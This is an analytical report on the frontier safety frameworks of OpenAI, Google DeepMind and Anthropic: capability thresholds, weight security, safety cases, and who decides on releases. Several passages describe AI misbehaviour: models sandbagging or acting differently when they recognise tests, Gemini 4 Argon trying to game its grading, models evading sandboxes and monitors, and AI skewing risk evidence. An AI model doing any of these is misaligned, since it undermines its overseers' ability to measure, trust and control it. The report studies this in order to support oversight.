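Google DeepMind allows for this uncertainty by setting an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level, which leaves a safety buffer between the two. According to version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a critical level. The alert is meant to go off when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment.

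Suppose the critical level corresponded to a score of 80 on some test. If models gained up to 15 points between assessments and outsiders could add 5 more with better tools, Google DeepMind would have to set the alert at 60 or lower. In reality no single score marks the critical level, and the company may use expert opinion as well as test results to define the alert. If progress speeds up, the buffer between the alert and the critical level becomes too small, and the company may test more often or adjust the alert.

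When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on new safeguards. But if the company finds that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may respond by changing the alert threshold. This makes sense if the original threshold was set too cautiously, but outsiders would need to see the company's reasons to judge whether the change was justified or just convenient.

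Google DeepMind conducts a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the company believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Staff must therefore predict roughly what a full assessment would find before they decide whether to run it, and they may use lighter versions of the early warning tests to help them predict this. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

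### Acting as if a model has crossed the threshold

A developer can treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is below it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required this in May 2025. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold even after foreseeable improvements in how people used it. To do so, it had to identify the likely routes to harm, test for the skills they required, try hard to elicit those skills, and forecast how much results might improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic expected that, for a substantial period, it might be unable to rule out the risk even though a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold.

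That situation arose with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a set of stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced Opus 4 as the company's first model released under them. The relevant threshold, an earlier form of CB-1, concerned the same kind of help to novices but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System card* for the model describes a trial with human participants, expert red-teaming and several automated biology tests. After these, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 could give this kind of help. It released Claude Sonnet 4, from the same family, under the lower standard, ASL-2.

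Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 required the stronger protections. It described the decision as a proactive step that let it practise with the safeguards before it needed them, and said it might remove them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. The decision was less voluntary than this suggests, because the company's own rule required the safeguards if it could not rule out the risk.

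OpenAI gave its first High rating for biology in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. This was also a precaution. In its later governance framework, OpenAI explains that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

This approach lets a developer apply safeguards without waiting for proof, which might come only after somebody had used the model to cause harm. It also gives the developer less reason to leave its tests inconclusive. But the developer never has to say whether the model had the capability. Anthropic notes that once the necessary safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. It says only that it "conservatively treated" models before Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and that Mythos 5.1 is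 generally more capable. Nobody can later prove such a statement wrong, so outsiders cannot use it to check the company's judgement.

### Anthropic's 2026 judgements on novel weapons

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also believed that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

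Anthropic had rewritten the threshold a month earlier, so that significant help was no longer enough to cross it. Mythos 5, as Anthropic described it, gave the degree of help that the old wording required, but not necessarily at the scale of harm it required.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. It found modest gains over Mythos 5, but also weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and mistakes that only an expert would notice. Although Anthropic determined that neither model had crossed the threshold, it still restricted access to both models' abilities in dual-use biology research.

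The next determination relied heavily on this one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, the company treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It explained that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic released the model with the expanded biology safeguards it already used for its Fable models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and Frontier Design, the firm that had run the crop exercise, among the outside organisations that tested the model before release.

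Comparing a new model with the previous one is efficient, but it lets small gains add up unnoticed, which a fixed baseline is supposed to prevent. The list of remaining weaknesses offers partial protection, since the argument would presumably fail for a model that had overcome all of them. Anthropic has not said how many a model would have to overcome before the argument failed.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards so that anyone can use it. Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes results from another exercise, in which teams had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing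 the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

Mowshowitz agreed with the determination but not with how Anthropic reached it. Mowshowitz thinks the company collects a great deal of data, then decides largely on intuition, and should state what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. The estimate of working days nearly doubled in seven weeks, and readers cannot tell whether 30 days would have changed the outcome. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would give warning of a sudden jump, for instance if someone found a way around the weaknesses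 Anthropic relies on. Earlier in the year, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz had also endorsed a release while warning that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

Setting a threshold score in advance would address part of this criticism, but the score could be falsely precise if the tests did not measure the real danger well. It would be more workable to ask the company to write down beforehand which results would change its mind. Outsiders could then compare its decision with that standard, even if the standard left room for interpretation.

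### Measuring help to people

Most of this evidence concerns what a model can do in a test, but the biological thresholds concern what people can do with its help. In an uplift trial, researchers measure this help more directly by giving one group access to the model and another group only ordinary resources, then comparing their results.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one human uplift trial by Anthropic and none by the six other developers it examined, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Such a trial can show whether a model improves a written plan, but not whether the participants could carry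 it out. In groups this small, one or two unusually able people can also shift the result.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial that tested whether help from AI models made 153 novices better at practical biology. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the people who had AI help were simply more skilled to begin with. The models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

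This is good evidence against the assumption that a model with impressive test scores can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. It also suggests that the precautionary decisions of 2025 may have come before models gave novices much practical help. But the trial was too small to exclude a moderate effect. For example, if its 153 participants were split equally into two groups and half of those without AI help completed a task, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about plus or minus 16 percentage points. A trial of that size could easily miss an increase in the success rate from 50 to 60 percent. The trial also tested only novices, so it doesn't show how much a model would help trained scientists, who are the concern of CB-2.

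The more serious limit is that trial results quickly go out of date. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, more than half a year after the models they tested were new, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 seven weeks apart. A laboratory trial that takes months cannot inform a release decision on that schedule unless the company waits for it. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Developers could still use occasional trials to learn how well their faster tests predict the help a model gives in practice, and so how much weight to give those tests.

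### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its case on misaligned AI that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control. A model in the lowest tier can tell that it is being evaluated if prompted, and may subtly underperform when instructed to. A model in the middle tier could reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods.

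Sandbagging, where a model fails on purpose, would invalidate the calculation about failed tasks. The formula counts each failure as evidence that the model lacks the ability, but 60 deliberate failures provide no more evidence than one. Removing the model's safety training does not solve this, because a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests may still recognise a test and fail it deliberately.

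Tests of a model's behaviour have a similar weakness. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. The sabotage result is reassuring only to the extent that Argon did not know it was being tested, and its attempts to game its grading are a reason to check whether it knew.

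## What a developer must do once a threshold is crossed

When a developer determines that a model has a dangerous ability, or decides to act as if it does, its framework calls for two kinds of safeguards. One kind protects the model's weights from theft, and the other limits what users, or the model itself, can do with the ability. Frameworks differ over when these safeguards must be ready, how good they must be, and whether a developer may use weaker ones because a rival has done so.

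### Protecting the weights

How much security the weights need depends on which thief the developer wants to stop. RAND, an American research organisation, describes five security levels, which AI companies often cite:

1. Level 1 stops amateurs.
2. Level 2 stops professional hackers who are looking for easy targets.
3. Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Level 4 stops routine operations by the most capable hacking organisations, which are mainly state agencies.
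5. Level 5 stops the operations to which those organisations give top priority.

RAND considers Level 5 "currently not possible", as Anthropic noted in February 2026, and expects that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, in use since May 2025, are more modest and do not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders who work for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons scenario behind ASL-3 requires many people to have unguarded access to a model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. This reasoning suits a threshold about novices, but not an ability so dangerous that a single theft by one government could be disastrous. For its higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends roughly Level 4. It also recommends that, once AI can automate research, even a malicious employee with the greatest possible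 access, including the chief executive, should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists controls instead of naming a RAND level. For models with High capability, staff get only the access their jobs require, more than one person approves changes to critical infrastructure, a team watches for intrusions around the clock, and outside auditors check the controls. The list doesn't show which attackers OpenAI expects to keep out.

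### Limiting use

OpenAI groups safeguards against malicious users by which of three claims they support. The first is that users cannot get dangerous help, because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks. The second is that monitors will catch people who do get help before they can cause unacceptable harm. The third is that the people with access can be trusted, for example because the company has verified their identities. A company can rely more on one claim than another. It might offer a model with few refusals to a small number of vetted laboratories, and a heavily guarded version to everyone else.

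To prevent misuse involving known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It exempts some trusted users from this screening, pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and gathers intelligence on how people try to misuse its models.

These measures do little about a misaligned model, which may cause harm without any malicious user. OpenAI's safeguards against such a model include restricting its internet access and permissions, recording its actions in logs that nobody can edit, and having another AI supervise it. To test the supervision, OpenAI suggests that testers train an agent to be hostile, or pretend to be one, and see how much of the harmful behaviour the monitors detect.

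According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI estimated in August that continuous monitoring of its research systems adds about 20 percent to the computing power the monitored work requires. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, OpenAI halts the process that caused it.

### Training, internal use and release

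Safeguards that a developer applies only at release do not cover training or use by its own staff. Attackers can steal a model before its release, and a misaligned model may have more chances to do damage inside the company than outside.

OpenAI sets different requirements for its two capability levels. At High, it must have security controls in place during development and safeguards against misuse ready before external deployment. A model with High cyber capability also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, because a model that is good at hacking might get past the sandboxes and monitors that contain it. For High capability in AI research, OpenAI requires only the security controls.

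Once a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards when it published the framework in April 2025, and it promised to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it did. It first applied the Critical label in September 2026, to the cyber abilities of its model Astra, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

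OpenAI's other documents divide the stages differently. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers models the company has deployed externally, and internal ones only in some cases, where a model might circumvent oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists sandboxes for the research stage, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment for release.

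Google DeepMind's deployment test for misuse thresholds covers only external deployment. A model that could help terrorists build a weapon might therefore be used throughout the company without having passed the test. This is partly reasonable, because a company knows who its employees are and can watch them more closely than it can the public. But the company must then rely on its other security measures to stop a malicious employee or an intruder using an employee's account.

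Anthropic ties few of its current duties to a stage. It promises to maintain its weapons protections continuously, and to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. When it determines that a model it has already deployed internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Readers therefore learn of the risk after staff have begun using the model.

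### How good the safeguards must be

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The residual risk is acceptable | A "strong argument" that, for example, users and thieves will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Main document | Safeguards Report | Safety case | Risk Report |
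| Force | A condition for releasing High models and for developing Critical ones | A condition for external deployment at the misuse thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet unconditionally |

None of these standards contains a number, so someone must judge how much risk is too much. OpenAI narrows the judgement a little by choosing, for each safeguard, a measure of effectiveness and a level the safeguard must reach. For instance, it could require expert testers to fail to find a jailbreak within a set number of hours. If OpenAI published those levels before testing, outsiders could see whether a safeguard had passed. But the company promises only to publish information about its safeguards, and it may summarise or redact that information.

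Anthropic's standard becomes more demanding as models improve. When AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, Anthropic recommends that developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. But its Risk Reports also include a judgement on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic can therefore conclude that it lacks a strong argument for safety and still decide to continue.

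### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

Suppose a company wants to offer a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The company might try to show that one version of the model, available through its website, does not make such an attack significantly more likely. It could argue that filters block nearly all dangerous requests, that monitors catch most users who get past the filters, and that nobody likely to misuse the model can steal it. Each argument would need its own evidence. For the first, this could include results from people paid to attack the filters.

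Writing the argument down exposes assumptions that a list of safeguards can hide. If the filters miss 1 percent of dangerous requests and the monitors miss 10 percent of what gets through, one might expect both to fail once in a thousand attempts:

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

This holds only if the filters and monitors fail independently. If every disguise that gets a request past the filters also fools the monitors, the rate is 1 in 100, ten times higher. A reviewer can ask for evidence on whether the failures are independent.

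OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extended the idea to training. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be difficult, because AI models behave in complex new ways at each new level of capability.

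*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes what the documentation should cover. To reduce the chance that a model learns bad behaviour, the developer should review its training data and fix exercises that let the model earn a high score by cheating. It should also check whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. To contain the model, the developer should secure the sandbox and the research systems that host it, keep attacking them to find weaknesses, and store tamper-proof records of what its agents do. Its monitors should catch nearly all known kinds of misaligned behaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the training run should pause automatically.

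Once the training team has written its case, another staff member looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond before senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or grade other models, so that they can undo the effects.

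The dissenting report may be the most useful of these steps, because people who have spent months on a training run have trouble finding the flaws in their own case for it. When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases can be relied on this heavily. The paper criticises a stricter system than any company has adopted, in which outside auditors can make a developer halt if its safety case fails to convince them. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects that auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under strong pressure to let development continue, and that dangerous models would go ahead "with a stamp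 of approval".

Westover also objects that a safety case for deployment ignores other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research methods, and that it may stop a developer too late. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the worry about timing, since they apply to training, but they do not address the worry about judgement. A company that reviews its own safety case is under the same commercial pressure as Westover's auditors and is less independent. Without a safety case, though, the company would still have to make the same judgement, and its critics would have less to examine.

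### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the largest change to any of these rules on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its policy with version 3.0. It removed language that described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That language had implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

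Anthropic's earlier promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it changed. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor bringing the world close to catastrophe. In the second version, a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. If Anthropic lowered them, it would have had to put serious effort into persuading the US government to act.

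For each threshold, Version 3.0 lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining weapons-related ASL-3 protections. A second list covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, including the "strong argument" standard and RAND Level 4 security. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place.

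#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, a situation in which each party acting alone has good reason not to do what would be best if everyone did it. The argument has four steps:

1. The risk to the world depends on all developers together.
2. If one developer pauses, others with weaker safeguards may continue.
3. The developer that pauses falls behind, and loses its ability to do research on the most advanced models and to influence the industry.
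4. That lost research and influence would have reduced the risk by more than the developer's own models added to it.

Few people would dispute the first two steps, and the third is plausible if the pause is long. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, because nobody can measure how much safer a company's presence makes its rivals, and the company has a commercial interest in a high estimate. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

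Anthropic's other reasons came from experience. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence to persuade governments and other companies, but the tests left it uncertain whether its models had crossed one. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It cited RAND's view of Level 5 to show how hard the safeguards were, but that view does not show that Level 4, the level in Anthropic's recommendations, is out of reach.

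Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier helped develop the if-then idea, led the work on version 3.0. Williams and Freund report his argument that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause. Since the evidence was so often ambiguous, the company could then give a misleading picture of the risk even if everyone involved was trying to be honest.

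Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold fits this argument, because the new rules let the company announce this without having to stop. But one case cannot show that it would have stayed silent under the old rules. A declaration also does less to reduce the risk when the company has to do less after making it.

#### Criticism and partial defence

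Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic had broken a promise to pause, it would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators. A pause would have been a believable signal of danger because it was costly, and it might have pushed others to act. Williams and Freund do not expect the same effect if Anthropic reports that the risk is unacceptable but justifies deployment anyway.

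They also fault Anthropic for not correcting the widespread belief that its promise was binding, and they worry that companies which copied its policy will now weaken their own. In their view, Anthropic's argument implies that it should push harder for regulation. It could also have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. These promises would have been a relatively small burden and would not have depended on what rivals did.

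But they came to see the change more positively. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but by its own account it would then have lost its place at the frontier. It could also have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but this would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred Anthropic's choice to drop the promise openly and publish more about its reasoning. They also valued its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, and its Risk Reports' coverage of some internal models.

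Their defence is strongest against the charge that Anthropic gave up a reliable safeguard, because they had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. It is weaker as a case for what replaced the promise. Anthropic sets the roadmap's goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. The goals are not binding, so missing one may embarrass the company but does not require it to hold back a model.

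### Weighing what rivals do

In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic describes three situations in which its rivals' conduct affects its own duties. In two of them it promises to delay development and deployment if necessary, but only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its automated-research threshold:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
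- **Its competitors are all careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will then delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

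The promises to delay are narrow. One depends on clear evidence of a lead, which is hard to obtain because several companies release models of similar strength. The other doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not promise to.

Anthropic also has rules for arguing that its models add little to an existing danger. If the risk from such AI systems across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument, its Risk Report must compare its models with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

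OpenAI's clause allows it to adjust its safeguards for any High or Critical capability if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but its minimum safeguards still depend on those of the least careful company.

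OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it makes its ordinary assessment of whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't separately require itself to announce when this baseline changes the result, so it could accept weaker safeguards through the ordinary assessment without making the announcement that the adjustment clause requires.

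Google DeepMind includes marginal risk among the factors it considers when it decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. All three companies can therefore take account of dangers that others have already created. The reasoning is sound for one company at a time, but it can fail for the industry. Suppose five companies each release a model that independently carries a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each adds only about one percentage point to the danger from the other four, but together they create a chance of almost 5 percent:

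1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049

### One model under three frameworks

A hypothetical model can significantly help people with a basic scientific education make a known biological weapon. Its filters are as robust as Anthropic's first classifiers, and its developer's security meets the required standard. But testers have just found a jailbreak that gets past the filters after a day's work. A competitor already sells a model with the same ability and much weaker refusals.

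At OpenAI, the model has High capability. Staff can use it because OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. The jailbreak undermines the claim that users cannot get dangerous help, so OpenAI might rely on monitoring or offer the model only to vetted customers. It could also use its adjustment clause to release the model generally if it confirms what the competitor has done, concludes that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announces that it will lower its requirements, and remains more protective than that competitor.

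Google DeepMind could use the model internally without passing its deployment test for misuse. To release it, the company would need a safety case showing that the residual risk is acceptable. Because the competitor's model would reduce the marginal risk, the company might accept a jailbreak of its filters that it would otherwise have had to fix.

Anthropic's filters meet the minimum in its plan, even though the jailbreak may leave it without the strong argument it recommends to the industry. Anthropic expects to meet that higher standard but does not guarantee it. It could release the model and explain the decision, but it would need approval from the board and the trust if the competitor's model played a major role. If the filters were weaker than Anthropic's first classifiers, a release would break its commitment whatever the competitor did. On this point Anthropic's rule is firmer than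 OpenAI's, which OpenAI can relax when a competitor is careless.

The order changes if a later version of the model can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, unless it could use the adjustment clause because of a careless competitor's model. Anthropic would have to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its critical AI development, and publish its findings subject to outside review. But if a competitor with weak safeguards was close behind, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply, so it could continue.

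## Who makes the decision inside each company

At each company, evaluators usually test a model and write up the results, colleagues criticise the write-up, and senior executives approve or refuse the next step. The companies differ most in who makes that final decision. Anthropic assigns it to two people and OpenAI to one, while Google DeepMind's current framework does not specify who makes it.

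### Anthropic's joint approval

Anthropic makes its main judgements about risk in its Risk Reports, periodic assessments of the overall risk from its models. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic prepares and approves each report in four steps:

1. Experts on its staff assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
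3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) receive the report together with the comments. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Sending the comments with the report helps because the chief executive and the RSO see a colleague's objection even if the drafters reject it, and neither can later tell the board that nobody raised the problem. But the board and the trust usually learn of a decision only after the two executives have made it.

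They have a say beforehand only when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, because they must then approve the Risk Report. Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the role is "major". The RSO probably does, since the RSO makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. The RSO would then be deciding whether to give up the final say.

Anthropic handles a similar question better elsewhere in the policy. It must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that the omitted information is important. A similar rule for marginal risk would let the board take over a decision that the executives had wrongly kept for themselves.

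Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it kept releasing models seven weeks apart, as it did in the autumn of 2026, it would release roughly two to four models per report. Between reports, the clearest authority for a release is the Responsible Scaling Officer's standing duty to approve deployment decisions. If Anthropic starts using a riskier model internally during that time, it promises to explain in the next report how it decided and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

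### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The RSO is a member of staff responsible for carrying out the policy. Anthropic lists six duties, and notes that there may be others:

1. propose updates to the policy as needed
2. approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
3. check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy
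4. oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
5. receive and deal with reports that the company may have broken the policy
6. make judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has a duty to approve decisions, so the role is more than advisory. The RSO also reviews contracts, which supports this duty because refusing a release is more expensive once the company has promised the model to a business partner by a certain date.

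The power to interpret the policy may matter just as much. For example, an RSO who decides what counts as "significant" help with a known weapon can settle whether a model has crossed the threshold before anyone discusses deployment.

One person therefore helps write the rules, interprets them, approves decisions under them and hears complaints that the company has broken them. This puts someone who knows the policy well in charge of the work, but the RSO may have to investigate a decision he or she approved. Anthropic reduces this conflict by letting staff take a complaint to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

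Version 2.2 of the policy also required the RSO to tell the board promptly about violations that posed serious risks. In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to tell the board, but it assigns the task to "we" instead of the RSO. If the board were not told, it would now be harder to establish who was responsible.

#### Who has held the post

Anthropic's policy does not name the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the company has announced who holds the post. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was then chief technology officer, held it for its first year. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over.

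Companies have good reasons to choose someone this senior. A co-founder who runs research can understand the evidence, get more tests done and refuse a release with less fear for their career than a junior compliance officer might have. But a chief science officer is also responsible for making the company's models better, so when a model becomes powerful enough to worry about, success in that job creates a problem for the same person to handle in their safety role.

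Both men also owned enough of Anthropic that Forbes put them on its 2025 list of billionaires. An officer with shares worth $1 billion would lose $10 million on paper if a delayed release reduced the company's value by 1 percent. Shares also give their owner a reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the company, but the owner can lose no more than the shares are worth, and the harm to everyone else could exceed that.

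Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge weakens their financial motive, but it leaves them a fifth of a very large sum, and founders usually want their company to succeed for other reasons too.

The outsiders who review Anthropic's Risk Reports must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Anthropic sets no comparable rule for the RSO. Such a rule would be hard to apply to an employee, since staff at AI companies commonly receive shares, but Anthropic could still bar the RSO from running research, or pay the RSO in a way that does not depend on the company's value.

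#### If the chief executive and the RSO disagree

Anthropic gives the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) together, but it does not explain what happens if one approves and the other refuses. The most natural reading is that both must agree, so either can stop a model. This fits the RSO's separate duty to approve deployment decisions, which would mean little if the chief executive could release a model without the RSO's approval.

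Even on this reading, the strength of the RSO's veto depends on who can replace the officer. Anthropic does not specify in the policy who appoints the RSO, whom the RSO reports to, how long the RSO serves or who can remove them. The veto is much stronger if only the board can remove the RSO than if the chief executive can appoint a new one the day after a refusal, in which case it delays a release by only a day.

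The board could also settle a disagreement, since it oversees the chief executive, but the policy does not require either of them to raise it with the board. They might instead negotiate until both are willing to sign, for example by releasing the model to fewer customers. The compromise may be sensible, but nobody else would learn that one of them had thought the original plan unsafe. Anthropic could fix most of this problem by adding to the policy that a refusal stands until the board has heard from both.

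### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI separates advising from deciding. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests on the model. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff submit the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of leaders from across the company.

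The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can conclude that the model does not have High or Critical capability and recommend nothing further.

For a model that has crossed a threshold, the SAG also reads a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to make its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This discourages needless delay, but it also puts pressure on members with a vague but serious worry, because they may not yet be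 able to name a targeted remedy.

The SAG sends all its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines in Appendix B of the framework as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy a model and whether to accept the residual risk. The SAG cannot delay a decision by withholding its advice, since OpenAI states that the leadership can decide without it and that the SAG has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse the leadership's decisions.

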